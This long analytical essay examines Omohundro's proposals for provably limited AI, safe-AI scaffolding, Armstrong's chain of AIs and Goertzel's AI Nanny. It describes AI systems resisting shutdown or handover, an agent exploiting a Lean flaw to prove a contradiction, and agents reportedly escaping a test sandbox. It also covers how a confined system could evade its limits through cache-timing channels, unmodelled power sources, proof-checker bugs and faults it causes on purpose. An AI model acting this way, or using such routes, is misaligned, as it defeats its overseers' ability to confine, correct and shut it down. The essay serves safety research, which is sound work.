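Negotiation depends on what would happen without it, so Omohundro also considered how a war between machines might go. A system with too little matter or free energy can neither defend itself nor attack successfully. An attacker whose resources are a large enough multiple of the defender's can win by overwhelming each small part of the defender. Between these extremes, the defender may hold out for a long time against a stronger attacker.

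Nobody knows how large the multiple has to be. Physics sets upper limits on how much information a region can hold and how fast matter can compute, and engineering designs suggest what might be achievable. Omohundro cited a design by the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler for a computer that would perform $10^{10}$ gigaflops, or $10^{19}$ operations a second, in a one-millimetre cube. But these figures apply to computers built for efficiency, which are compact to keep delays short. In a war, systems would spread out for protection and try to make their opponents waste resources on observing and predicting them.

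The unknown multiple determines how soon the enforcers have to find a harmful system. Suppose they control 1,000 units of resources, and a harmful system starts with one unit and doubles its resources every month. If they need ten times its resources to win, they have to act before it reaches 100 units, which takes about six and a half months. If they need a hundred times its resources, they have about three months. If safety limits also make the enforcers half as efficient, they have one month less.

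Even when they never fight, strong enforcers reduce $p$, the chance of winning in the condition for an attack, for every system that might attack. Omohundro similarly wrote that peaceful negotiations are much more likely to succeed if the enforcers could win a war.

The need for early detection led him to consider pervasive surveillance, which he wanted to balance against people's desire for freedom. He thought intelligent systems might offer a compromise by watching only for precisely specified kinds of dangerous behaviour while provably keeping everything else private. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a related proposal by Shulman for treaties, in which AI inspectors could have unlimited access to a country's secrets but report only violations.

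It is hard to specify what surveillance should look for. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that attempts to draw a clear line between narrow and general AI have failed, and that a general AI would probably take much less infrastructure to build than a nuclear weapon. They add that cutting-edge research tends to need large investments, which even modest surveillance might detect. A narrow definition of danger would protect privacy but miss unexpected kinds of systems, and a system that knew the definition could stay just outside it. Privacy is also hard to guarantee, since researchers have repeatedly identified people from supposedly anonymous data.

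### Enforcers that must already be safe

Sotala and Yampolskiy have a more basic objection. Even if AI develops gradually, AIs will eventually hold great power, and neither humans nor narrow programs will be able to police them. The enforcers will have to be powerful AIs themselves, and someone must first know how to build them with compatible values. If most of them share a flaw, nothing stops them from uniting against people instead of against a misbehaving system. The objection applies equally to a community of AIs that watch one another and to a single guardian such as Ben Goertzel's proposed AI Nanny.

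Armstrong suggested a chain in which humans check an AI slightly more intelligent than themselves, which checks a slightly more intelligent one, and so on. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that this made the task easier, because someone would still have to build a trustworthy first AI, and the chain would fail if any member misjudged the next. They concluded that researchers should concentrate on designing safe AI, because enforcement can't work without safe design, and a good enough design might succeed even if AI developed too fast for enforcement.

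The objection shows that enforcement can't be the first line of defence, but it doesn't make enforcement redundant. Sotala and Yampolskiy themselves stress that making some AIs safe is not enough if other people can build dangerous ones. An inspector that can only report violations may also be easier to make safe than a system that acts freely in the world. Omohundro's scaffolding strategy starts with provably limited systems because, as he acknowledged, "the technologies we need to solve the problems may themselves cause problems".

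## Proving limits on a single system

A chess robot's motives matter much less if it can't leave its machine, exceed its energy budget or run past its allotted time. Omohundro wanted early systems to have limits like these, backed by formal verification. This is a mathematical proof that a system, as described by a formal model, meets a stated requirement. The abstract of *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* calls such systems "provably safe but limited".

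Omohundro didn't think ordinary programming was good enough. In February 2013, he recalled the $500 million Ariane 5 rocket that exploded shortly after take-off in 1996 because its software tried to fit a 64-bit number into 16 bits. Nobody had been looking for that flaw, but he expected autonomous systems to look for such flaws and to find subtler ones than human attackers do.

### From testing to proof

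A test shows that a program behaves properly on one input, but safety is a claim about every input. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, write the claim as

$$\mathsf{Safe}(P):=\forall x\,\forall s\;\neg\mathsf{Viol}(P,x,s)$$

In words, the claim is that the program $P$ never violates the requirement, whatever the input $x$ and however many steps $s$ it runs. Testing can refute this with one bad input but can't prove it while any inputs remain untested. A proof usually covers all inputs by using an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, stays true after every step the program can take, and rules out a violation.

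Suppose the chess robot has to request energy from a small gatekeeper program, which allows it 100 units in total. The gatekeeper keeps a record $u$ of the units spent. It grants a request for $r\ge0$ units only if $u+r\le100$, and then adds $r$ to $u$. The invariant is $u\le100$. It holds at the start, when $u$ is 0. A refused request doesn't change $u$, and a granted one raises it to a total that the gatekeeper has just checked. The robot therefore never gets more than 100 units, however clever it is, because the proof doesn't depend on any information about the robot.

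The proof needs an accurate description of the machine. If the gatekeeper stores numbers in 8 bits, it can count to 255 and then starts again from 0. When the robot has spent 90 units and asks for 200 more, the gatekeeper calculates a total of 34 instead of 290 and grants the request. If the formal model includes this wraparound, the proof fails at the addition, which exposes the bug. A proof based on ordinary arithmetic would still be valid, but it wouldn't apply to the real machine.

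The limit Nayebi found for rewritten agents applies to programs in general, so no procedure can correctly sort all of them into safe and unsafe ones. But Kang and Kim point out that this doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. They conclude that engineers should design a system containing an AI agent so that the system can be proven safe before deployment.

### What seL4 proved and what it cost

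When Omohundro was writing, the seL4 operating-system kernel was a leading example of what verification could do. A kernel has unlimited access to the hardware and controls what all other programs may use, so a flaw in it can defeat any limit on them. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) said they believed theirs was the first formal proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel always follows its specification.

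They described the kernel at three levels: an abstract specification of what each operation does, a detailed design, and 8,700 lines of C code. They then proved that every step the C code can take corresponds to a step the detailed design allows, and that the design corresponds to the abstract specification in the same way. Engineers can therefore prove many further properties on the shorter abstract specification and carry them over to the code. The proof doesn't depend on the programs running on the kernel behaving well. In the model, programs can make any change to the parts of the machine they can access, so the result covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones.

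The proof shows that, under its assumptions, the kernel never crashes or enters an endless loop. Designing and coding the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, with 11 spent on seL4 itself and the rest on general tools and research. The proof is 200,000 lines long, about 23 for every line of C, and Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* estimates that it would fill 3,500 printed pages. Testing and student projects had found 16 bugs in the C code before the main work on this stage of verification began, and verification found another 144. Many were simple slips, but some of these could have crashed the kernel or created security holes.

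Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. They also acknowledged a cynic's objection that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification.

Proving limits on a kernel is much easier than proving them on an intelligent robot, because a kernel's designers can state in full what it should do. Omohundro hoped eventually to prove constraints on systems acting freely in the world, but said that the first systems would need severely restricted environments. His initial limits are closer to those a kernel enforces than to a theory of good behaviour.

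### Four limits for early systems

Omohundro gave four examples of constraints that early systems should provably obey. The table matches each with the drive it most directly holds back.

| Provable limit | Drive | What the chess robot can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Run only on specified hardware | Replication | Copy itself to other computers |
| Use only specified resources | Resource acquisition | Take extra electricity or processor time |
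| Shut down reliably in specified conditions | Self-preservation | Keep playing when those conditions arise |
| Limit self-improvement so that the other limits last | Self-improvement | Install a version of itself without the limits |

Omohundro didn't pair them up in this way, but wrote that the four properties together would do much to counteract the drives because the system couldn't gain more resources. In undated slides, he added a fifth property, that any computation the program starts must also obey the other four. This rules out the separate agent from his Memphis talk.

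None of the limits stops the robot from protecting its goal or covers what it tells people. If it persuades its operator to double its energy budget, it is still using only specified resources, so the proof still holds.

### A fence and a system that wants to cross it

Designers can in principle impose such limits on any system, whatever its utility function, but Omohundro's warning about inaccurate models applies to all of them. An ordinary program may run for years without reaching a state where the model is wrong, but a system that would gain by breaking its limits has a reason to look for one.

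Suppose the designers model all the robot's electricity as passing through one meter. The robot discovers that its network cable also carries a little power, and uses that too. It has then exceeded its energy budget, even though the theorem about the meter is still true.

Real hardware has produced similar surprises. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, discuss a few lines of code that read an item from a list only after checking that its position is within the list. A processor keeps recently used data in a small store called the cache. In a reasonable-looking model, one could prove that the code affects only the parts of the cache that can hold its own variables. But many modern processors predict the outcome of the check and start reading before it finishes. If the prediction is wrong, they discard the result but leave traces elsewhere in the cache, which the Spectre attack uses to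 steal secrets. Murray and van Oorschot point out that even a model that includes this behaviour may omit another exotic feature that researchers will discover next year.

They also quote Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 paper, as saying that an attacker looking for weaknesses in a verified kernel should look at the proof's assumptions. This also helps defenders, who can concentrate on a short list of assumptions instead of 7,500 lines of code, though it doesn't help them with an assumption that nobody has noticed.

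AI systems now carry out the sort of search Omohundro feared. Kang and Kim describe how, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment chained together several previously unknown weaknesses and escaped through the environment's package registry, the one component with limited internet access. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment but had not proved it secure, so no proof failed. Kang and Kim add that a fence confines a system only if every route out passes through it, which also has to be proved.

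Omohundro also proposed making systems "want" to obey their constraints, but he didn't think this was enough by itself. A robot may prefer to stay within 100 units of energy but misjudge how much a long calculation will use. And if its own model defines "energy used" as the meter reading, it can draw extra power from the network cable without any conflict with its goal. An external proof uses the designers' definition instead, so Omohundro wanted both. In this example, however, the designers made the same mistake about the meter, so both protections fail.

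The third part of his design is the set of built-in safe actions that he wanted to combine with the search for good ones. In one simple version, a checker examines the action $a^*$ that the search proposes, and the system does

$$a=\begin{cases}a^* & \text{if the checker accepts it}\\ a_0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $a_0$ is the built-in action. Suppose the robot starts within its limits, the checker accepts only actions that keep it there, and $a_0$ always keeps it there too. Then "the robot is within its limits" is an invariant, and the designers can prove it without understanding the search. If the robot has used 95 units and proposes an analysis that needs 8 more, the checker refuses. The robot instead makes the best move it has found so far, at a cost of 1 unit.

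This arrangement allows creativity inside the limits, but it needs a fallback that is safe in every situation the system can reach. A chess program can stop at almost any moment, but a robot carrying someone down a flight of stairs can't, so its designers would have to prove that some more complicated action was safe.

### Compilers and proof checkers

A proof about a program's source code is of little use if the machine runs something else. Omohundro illustrated this with *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), in which Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed how to hide a back door in a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions.

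Thompson first altered a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it translated the Unix login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would notice this, so he added a second alteration, which made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translated a clean copy of its own source. He could then delete them from the source. Every compiler built with the altered one would still contain the back door, but neither the compiler's source nor the login program's would show it. Even if somebody proved both sources correct, Thompson could still log in as any user.

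The 2009 seL4 proof assumed that the compiler was correct. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output on some kinds of processor, so users of those processors no longer have to trust the compiler. The page also recommends worrying more about the assumptions than about the proof itself, because computers can easily check proofs.

Omohundro wanted trust at every level of the system and thought proof checkers could provide the foundation for it. A proof checker is a program that confirms a proof is valid by checking each step. Finding a proof may take years or great intelligence, but checking it takes neither, so people can accept a proof from a source they distrust. Omohundro called proof checkers "short and easy to write" and said people could check the programs directly.

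Recent experience suggests that this was too optimistic. *Keel* (2026) reports 13 bugs in an existing proof checker, discovered while building a verified one for the Linux kernel. The existing checker left 7.2% of the proof steps in its own test files unchecked. One of its rules also lacked a necessary condition, so the checker applied it to every formula. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a checker that accepted a proof that "A or B" and "not-A or B" can't both be true, although both are true whenever B is. In another case, a program misread its input and produced a valid proof about the wrong problem.

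How much such bugs matter depends on who writes the proofs. An honest mathematician is unlikely to get a false theorem accepted by hitting one accidentally, but a system seeking permission to act has a reason to look for one, and AI models are good at finding them. Kang and Kim report that an OpenAI agent exploited a flaw in Lean, a widely used proof assistant, in two separate ways to prove a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. Lean's developers fixed the flaw. Omohundro's idea still works if the checker can be made reliable, but that takes more than writing a short program. The *Keel* team, for instance, proved the checker itself correct.

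### Leaks between programs

Omohundro's example of an inadequate model involved virtual machines, which share one physical computer but look to their users like separate ones. In a laboratory test, Zhang, Juels and colleagues used one virtual machine to extract a decryption key from another (*Cross-VM side channels and their use to extract private keys*, 2012).

The two machines shared a cache. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) illustrates how a shared cache can leak information between programs even when neither can read the other's memory. When one program uses some memory, it changes what is in the cache. The second program then finds that some of its own memory takes longer to read, and can infer which part of memory the first one used. Many such measurements together can reveal a cryptographic key.

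The same effect could help a confined chess robot get a message out. The robot could signal to another program that has an internet connection by using the cache in a pattern, without sending anything over the network itself. A proof about storage and network access would not rule this out. According to the seL4 list of assumptions, the kernel's confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes work to verify protections against such leaks as still under way.

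### Random faults and deliberate ones

Digital programs can have exact guarantees, but Omohundro noted that physical machines can have only probabilistic ones. A cosmic ray might flip a bit in memory and change a gatekeeper's record of spending from 90 units to 26. Designers can at best prove that such failures are very unlikely.

Redundancy makes computing errors less likely. Omohundro mentions the Univac I, an early computer built from unreliable vacuum tubes. It performed every calculation on two arithmetic units and compared the results. This works well because a random fault seldom affects both units in the same way.

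Suppose three safeguards protect the energy budget, each fails once in 1,000 uses, and the robot exceeds its budget only if all three fail at once. If $F_1$, $F_2$ and $F_3$ are the failures, then

$$P(F_1,F_2,F_3)=P(F_1)\;P(F_2\mid F_1)\;P(F_3\mid F_1,F_2)$$

If the failures are independent, the failure of one safeguard doesn't change the probability that the others fail. Each of the three factors is 1/1,000, so their product is one in a billion. The following table shows what happens when the failures are not independent.

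| Cause of failure | Chance that all three fail in one use | Expected number in a million uses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent random faults | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.001 |
| A shared fault, such as overheating, in 1 of 100,000 uses | About 1 in 100,000 | About 10 |
| One shared fault behind every failure | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A shared fault that the robot can cause at will | Up to 1 | Up to 1,000,000 |

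In the first three rows, each safeguard still fails only once in 1,000 uses, so testing them separately would not reveal the difference between these rows. In the last row, that figure is useless because the designers measured how often the fault happens by chance, and the robot now chooses when it happens. A fourth safeguard would make failure a thousand times less likely in the first row, but it would not help in the last if the same fault disabled it too.

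Omohundro foresaw this problem. He wrote that a system in conflict with its constraints would try to change the probabilities, for example by pushing its hardware out of thermodynamic equilibrium. A later attack, row hammer, does something similar using only software. By repeatedly reading the same rows of memory, a program can flip bits in neighbouring rows it has no permission to change. Murray and van Oorschot note that this violates an assumption behind many proofs, that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. A designer who had accounted only for cosmic rays would greatly underestimate the risk.

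Independent proof checkers can also fail together. Lean (2026) described a flaw in its main checker, fixed that July, that let a specially written proof establish any theorem. A separate checker, nanoda, didn't have the flaw. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered the Lean flaw, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda. A proof written in good faith would hardly ever trigger both bugs by chance, so a second checker still protects well against mistakes, but much less well against someone who can study both programs.

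Omohundro thought existing technology could probably make purely computational systems reliable enough to justify high confidence, but he noted in his slides that the hardware of the time was not designed for accurate modelling. He expected systems that act in the physical world to be harder. Future machines built with every atom in a specified place might be easier to model, since they would behave more like programs.

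### What the limits cost

Proof doesn't necessarily make a system slow. Klein and colleagues measured 224 processor cycles for a basic message between programs on seL4, compared with 206 for a hand-optimised rival, although they had not yet added the fast version to the verified code. The limits themselves are the greater drawback. Omohundro conceded that tightly constrained systems could not respond creatively to unexpected situations and would be less powerful than freer ones.

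His general fallback is for the robot to shut down when anything in the environment leaves tight bounds. Suppose the robot monitors 1,000 independent readings, and each strays harmlessly out of bounds for one hour in 100,000. The robot would shut down needlessly about once every 100 hours. Looser bounds would cause fewer interruptions but miss more real problems.

Murray and van Oorschot add that a proof can restrict where and how people use a system, because it applies only while its assumptions hold. The seL4 proofs, for example, assume that no device with direct memory access overwrites the kernel, so users must do without such devices or verify the software that controls them. The 2009 proof also covered only a single processor, and Trustworthy Systems is still verifying a version of the kernel for several processors.

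Changing a verified system also takes a lot of work. When Klein and colleagues altered less than 5% of seL4's code to add one feature that affected many other parts, repairing the proof took about a person-year. Small local improvements were easy to verify again. A self-improving robot that has to prove each change safe could therefore make minor adjustments with little effort, but a thorough redesign would be much harder unless it could automate the proofs.

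These drawbacks all add to the advantage of less limited systems. Omohundro accepted less power in the first generation because he thought even limited systems could be far more capable than those of his day, and he intended to use these limited systems to design stronger ones.

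## The safe-AI scaffolding strategy

Omohundro meant the limits on early systems to be temporary. A chess robot confined to its own hardware and 100 units of energy can't do much harm, but it also can't stop somebody else's robot, and it does little to help people decide what a less restricted machine should value. Omohundro thought both tasks required a new infrastructure, and that designing it would "probably require the use of powerful autonomous systems". If so, people would need safe, powerful AI to learn how to build such AI in the first place.

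He proposed to escape this circle in small steps. People would start with a provably limited system, use it to help design a slightly less limited one, and repeat.

### The wooden form under the arch

The strategy is named after the scaffolding used to build stone arches, which date back to the second millennium BC. A finished arch is stable because its stones press against one another and stone resists compression well, but a half-finished arch falls down. Builders therefore put up a wooden form, laid the stones on it, and removed it once the arch could support itself.

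In Omohundro's comparison, the provably limited systems are the wooden scaffolding that holds up a stone arch until it is finished. He didn't say what each stone represents, but the comparison suits his problem. Good values in one machine don't protect people from a harmful machine elsewhere, and enforcers with bad values are themselves dangerous. Good values and enforcement are each of little use without the other, so people need some other protection until both are in place.

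The analogy also makes the plan look better than it is. A mason knows the shape of the arch before starting, and a wooden form has no goals that could lead it to drop the stones. In Omohundro's plan, the form is an AI system that helps design the arch, and each new form depends on the one before it.

### What the first systems would do

Omohundro gave the most detailed sequence in slides from 2011, where he put the difficulty under the heading "Conundrum: Need AIs to do this!" He called the successive systems S1, S2 and S3. S1 runs on ordinary hardware of the time and has provable safety properties. People use it to design three things for the outside world: a "global immune system", a social contract for AI systems, and utility functions that represent human values. They also use it to design better hardware that is easier to model formally, and to design S2 to run on that hardware. S2 has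 fewer constraints than S1 but stronger formal guarantees. It improves on all these designs and helps to design S3, and so on.

The slides also schedule the other remedies: internal constraints, such as provable limits, for immediate use; the choice of preferences for the medium term; and social contracts, monitoring and policing for the long term. Scaffolding is therefore partly a timetable that starts with the remedy requiring the least agreement about values.

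Omohundro's 2012 chapter introduced the name "Safe-AI Scaffolding" and used a more general image of temporary scaffolds around heavy stone structures. It also put more weight on patience. People could build the first intelligent systems before settling every question about values, and deal with the hard ones "slowly and with careful forethought". Meanwhile, the early systems would help them redesign the internet in a formally verified way and simulate different social contracts. They would also help write laws precise enough for other intelligent systems to enforce, because Omohundro expected people to lose direct control once AI became more powerful than they were. He mentioned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and attempts at a universal constitution as material to build on.

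The arch analogy appeared in the February 2013 excerpts from what became the 2014 article. In these excerpts, Omohundro gave the early systems two main tasks, to model human values and governance and to prove that their less limited successors are safe. He expected the first task to need much new research. Positive psychology, the study of what makes people flourish, had become a formal field only in 1998, and nobody had yet expressed human virtues in a form a machine could use.

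Slides from October 2014 that share the article's title, *Autonomous technology and the greater human good*, describe a still broader setting. They list the parts of a "trusted infrastructure", starting with constrained AIs and including communication, identity, money, voting, energy and manufacturing.

As an example of one step of the plan, suppose the confined chess robot has been useful and its owners want a successor with 1,000 units of energy and a connection to an online bookshop. They ask the current system for a design, a formal model of the new machine, and a proof that the machine can send only book orders over the connection. They build the successor only if a proof checker accepts the proof.

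The strategy relies on weaker systems to design stronger ones. According to the 2012 chapter, a designer can be computationally simpler than what it designs. Evolution, for example, produced human brains without having a mind. However, evolution had no safety requirement to meet, and it discarded failures only after they had happened.

The owners have to trust the present system more for some of its outputs than for others. They can check the proof mechanically, even if they suspect its source. The formal model is harder to check, because they have to compare it with a physical machine, and a system with a reason to escape could leave out the feature that would let it. A model of human values is harder still, because no theorem can establish that a utility function captures what people care about, so the owners have to judge that themselves. A limited system that still cared only about chess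 could produce a flawless proof about the bookshop connection and also recommend a social contract that favors chess players.

### What Omohundro left open

Omohundro didn't specify the number of stages, which determines how long the plan takes and how often it can go wrong.

Omohundro also gave no explicit test for moving from one stage to the next. A proof that the successor is safe is the obvious candidate, but it would show only that the successor meets its specification, and somebody would still have to decide whether the specification is good enough. (Whether a system can prove this about a more capable successor is a separate problem in logic.) It is easy to specify "use no more than 100 units" but hard to specify how a robot can behave safely in a town. Omohundro expected that defining constraints for uncontrolled settings would probably require intelligent systems. The earlier stages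 would therefore have to produce the test for the later ones.

He also did not say who decides. In the texts, "we" build and use the systems, which could mean a company, a government or an international body. The choice becomes more important at each step, because whoever controls the early systems also controls the first drafts of the social contract. If the present system searches for a year and finds no proof, its owners could wait, ask for a less capable successor or accept a weaker guarantee. The plan has no rule to stop them from accepting the weaker guarantee.

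### How risk adds up over the stages

*Autonomous technology and the greater human good* promises "a high confidence of safety at each stage of development" in its abstract. In the 2013 excerpts, the promise is to build up powerful technologies "without significant risk along the development path". The second promise is stronger, because small risks at each stage add up over the whole path.

Let $p_i$ be the chance that stage $i$ fails disastrously if all the earlier stages were safe. The chance of a disaster somewhere in $n$ stages is

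$$P=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If each of 20 stages has an independent 0.1% chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is $1-0.999^{20}$, or about 2%. The following table shows other cases.

| Chance of failure at each stage | 5 stages | 20 stages | 100 stages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% |

To keep the total risk at 1% over 20 stages, the builders would have to hold the risk of each stage to about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Splitting one step into four smaller ones reduces the total risk only if each carries less than about a quarter of the original step's risk.

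There is little reason to expect the risk to stay the same from stage to stage. A bug in the proof checker might be harmless while the systems are too weak to find it and disastrous at the tenth stage. If the risk starts at 0.1% and grows by a fifth at every stage, the total over 20 stages is about 17%. The 2011 slides call for stronger guarantees as the systems are given more freedom. If the risk instead starts at 0.1% and halves at each stage, the total never exceeds 0.2%, however many stages there are. The plan is safe only if the builders' methods of proof improve faster than the systems' ability to evade them, and Omohundro offered no argument that they will.

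### Armstrong's chain

Armstrong made a similar proposal before his work on utility indifference: a chain of AIs in which each one checks a slightly more intelligent one. He set it out in his paper *Chaining God*, which the AI Alignment Forum dates to 2007. Armstrong (2008) summarised it in a mailing-list message as a way for limited humans to guide an AI far beyond their understanding. People would have to understand and trust only the lowest AI in the chain.

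The chain doesn't depend on mathematical proof. In a seminar abstract, Armstrong described it as reducing the hard problem of making an AI friendly to "the somewhat easier problem of trust", with room to add other precautions. It also gives people a clearer role than scaffolding does. Armstrong thought humans were very poor at predicting the consequences of some decisions but skilled at judging whether those consequences were acceptable. The top AI would therefore work out what a moral system would lead to, and people would accept or reject the result. He called the procedure political because the outcome would depend on what people decided along the way and how they decided it.

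The strategy depends on every safety judgment in the chain being correct. Suppose capability could be measured on a single scale and the goal is an AI about 1,000 times as capable as a person. If each AI can reliably judge the safety of one twice as capable as itself, the chain needs 10 links. If each can do so only for one 1.5 times as capable, it needs 18. If each link is right 99% of the time, the whole chain is right about 90% of the time with 10 links and 83% with 18. To match the 10-link chain, each link in the 18-link chain would have to be right about 99.4% of the time.

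LessWrong's *AGI chaining* lists the drawbacks that Armstrong recognised. Each layer can improve only as far as the one below can follow, supervision at every level slows development, and the chain learns only from present human values. Armstrong thought the approach was unlikely to produce anything near the best possible future, and he aimed instead for a very good one that didn't kill anybody.

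Armstrong's chain and Omohundro's scaffold also fail differently. Armstrong's intermediate AIs stay in place, so if one fails years later, people lose contact with the most powerful AI. Omohundro's early systems can be retired once their successors are complete, but any mistake they built into those successors remains, with no chain of intermediate AIs left to detect it.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

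Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher trying to build general AI, proposed a single interim system in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). It would be as far above humans as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a massive force of robots. It would look after the planet while people worked out how to create something much more intelligent with good results. Its built-in goals would include preventing dangerous technologies, helping to end disease and scarcity, and handing over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would also have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, increasing its intelligence quickly, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it.

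Goertzel based his case on a comparison of dangers. He argued that nobody can halt technology and that, as it advances, fewer and less skilled people can do more damage. In his view, a system that keeps its good goals through radical self-improvement would solve the problem but is beyond current science, while a nanny is "merely" a very large engineering project. In a comment on *LINK*, a post by Althaus (2011), Vladimir Nesov replied that a nanny seems even harder to build than a friendly AI, because the usual difficulties apply about as strongly and its designers also have to get one specific wish right. Nesov added that the idea was vague enough to give cover to many AI projects without changing them.

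Goertzel also responded directly to Omohundro's drives paper, which he called "an instant classic." He thought its arguments were mainly evolutionary and applied to an AI competing with others of similar power. The nanny would have no such rivals, so he expected no trouble from the drives. This misses most of Omohundro's argument. The chess robot resists being unplugged because it can't win games while unplugged, whether or not other robots exist. A nanny trying to end disease has the same reason to stay switched on and is far more able to make sure it does.

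The nanny's other goals could give it reasons not to hand over control. Suppose it scores 100 points a year for its work on health and scarcity, and expects its replacement to achieve only 90 by its own standards. If it looks 1,000 years ahead, it loses 10,000 points by handing over, so the mandate to leave has to be worth more than that. It also has a goal of preventing technologies that threaten its other goals, and a more intelligent AI could well be one. Goertzel admitted that designers can't specify such goals precisely, which he called "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". He gave the nanny a further goal of being open to the suggestion that it had misunderstood the others, but it might misunderstand that goal too.

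In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, a 2012 journal article, Goertzel allowed for a nanny that delays vastly superhuman AI either permanently or only temporarily. The permanent version avoids the handover, but it becomes the final system rather than a temporary scaffold.

Both plans use a restricted AI to gain time, but they differ in how much power it has at first. Omohundro's first system, S1, has almost no power over the world, and people extend its successors' powers as the proofs allow. Goertzel's nanny has power over nearly everything from the beginning, and only its goals and inhibitions restrain it. In its first year, the nanny could stop a rival project, which S1 could not. But an early mistake could also do more harm with the nanny, since everyone could lose their freedom, whereas a laboratory might lose some hardware with S1.

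### Owners who want a freer system

Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed scaffolding in three parts of their survey, including those on formal verification and programmed restrictions. They tentatively gave it as an example of a "tool-Oracle AI". An oracle AI only answers questions. A tool AI, in the charity analyst Holden Karnofsky's version, is "just a calculator" that computes what people ask for and leaves decisions to them.

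The oracle label fits S1 when it designs hardware and writes proofs. It fits the rest of the plan less well, because Omohundro's limits restrict where a system runs and what it uses but don't forbid it to act, and he wanted the later systems to be freer still. The objections to oracles still apply to the early stages. An oracle whose goal is accuracy could use more computing power to improve its answers, so it might slant its advice towards getting some. In scaffolding, the advice is the design of the next system, so a slanted answer would directly affect what gets built.

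Owners may also free a limited system on purpose, because it would be more useful to them if it could act on its own. Sotala and Yampolskiy's clearest example is financial trading, where programs decide in fractions of a second and a person who checked each trade would lose money. In warfare, they describe a shift from operators who must approve each shot to operators who step in only if something goes wrong. In some missile defence systems, the operator already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Competition makes each step toward autonomy hard to refuse. They also mention that somebody close to death might release a dangerous AI for even a small chance that it would save them.

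Even if people formally keep the final decision, they may stop exercising it. As doctors grew used to following APACHE, a program that advised them, it might come to effectively dictate treatment. An official who follows the machine's recommendation also avoids blame if things go wrong. The same could happen to the review between stages of scaffolding. After ten successors have passed review and worked well, the committee reviewing the eleventh will find it hard to justify a long delay, although the eleventh may be the first clever enough to exploit an old mistake.

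Omohundro knew about these pressures. In the February 2013 posts, he used high-frequency trading and missile defence to explain why people would build autonomous systems, and cited a 2010 Air Force report predicting that humans would be the weakest link in a wide array of systems by 2030. He added that an owner can copy an autonomous system cheaply, while a system that needs human attention is expensive to multiply. He expected very powerful autonomous systems "within the next decade or so". That leaves little time for the slow, careful work described in his 2012 chapter, since 20 stages would fit into ten years only if they averaged six months or less.

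His texts only partly address the owners' temptation. He expected even limited systems to be very capable, so owners would have something valuable to use while they waited. This helps if they compare a limited system with having none, but not much if they compare it with what a competitor has just released.

### Rivals who don't use a scaffold

Sotala and Yampolskiy's other objection is that one team's precautions don't stop another team from being careless. External limits would solve the problem only if every successful project adopted them, at least until somebody could build a safe AI that needs no limits. The publisher's summary of Omohundro's article, *Preventing AI from developing anti-social and potentially harmful behaviour* (2014), describes a sequence of provably safe systems which are then "applied to all future autonomous systems", but it doesn't explain who would make everyone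 apply them.

This objection is stronger because Omohundro himself conceded, in *Some simple systems would be very harmful* (2013), that safe systems need more resources than harmful ones to keep up. Even a large head start may not last. If the safe systems begin with 100 times the resources of an unrestricted rival and grow by 5% a month while the rival grows by 10%, the rival catches up after 99 months, a little over eight years. The safe systems have to stop it well before then, which is why Omohundro stressed early detection. He didn't expect detection to be easy. In an interview for Singularity Weblog's *Designing AI Infrastructures that Sustain the Human Race*, he said AI would be much harder to verify than nuclear weapons, because he believed that writing an advanced system takes only a PC and a basement.

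Omohundro's main defense against rival systems that ignored the limits was the infrastructure itself, since its immune system, enforceable laws and trusted hardware would all hinder them. He also looked for protections that don't depend on having more resources than the attacker. One idea in the 2012 chapter, "energy encryption", is to store energy in a form that can only be used with a secret key. If an attacker breaks in, the owner deletes the key and the energy becomes useless, so a rival that wants energy does better to trade for it. This gives a greedy system a reason not to attack, but it wouldn't deter a sadistic one, which would be pleased by the owner's loss.

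The October 2014 slides generalise the idea, arguing that superintelligences will not be all-powerful because mathematics, physics and cryptography limit them too. These limits matter for scaffolding because each system has to leave behind protections that a cleverer successor can't undo. The slides put the capacity of the visible universe at $10^{122}$ operations and conclude that, even as a quantum computer, it could not search 500 bits.

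The example is too optimistic because a quantum computer running Grover's algorithm, a search method published in 1996, could find a 500-bit key in about $2\times10^{75}$ steps, which is well within the limit. That is roughly the square root of the number of possible keys, about $3\times10^{150}$, which would be hopeless to try one at a time. A 1,000-bit key would push the quantum search past the limit again. But longer keys protect only against guessing, and a more intelligent opponent may find a weakness in the cipher or in the machine that stores the key.

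The early stages have to produce the immune system, the laws and the trusted hardware, so the project has the least protection from rivals while its own systems are weakest. This also makes delay dangerous. If there is a 1% chance each year that somebody else releases a disastrous system, ten years of careful stages carry an outside risk of about 9.6%, nearly five times the 2% risk from the 20 stages. Doubling the time spent on each stage would raise the outside risk to about 18%. Even if the extra time removed all the internal risk, the total risk would be higher than before, unless the first systems had already made it harder for anyone else to build a harmful one.

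## Can a system prove that its successor is safe?

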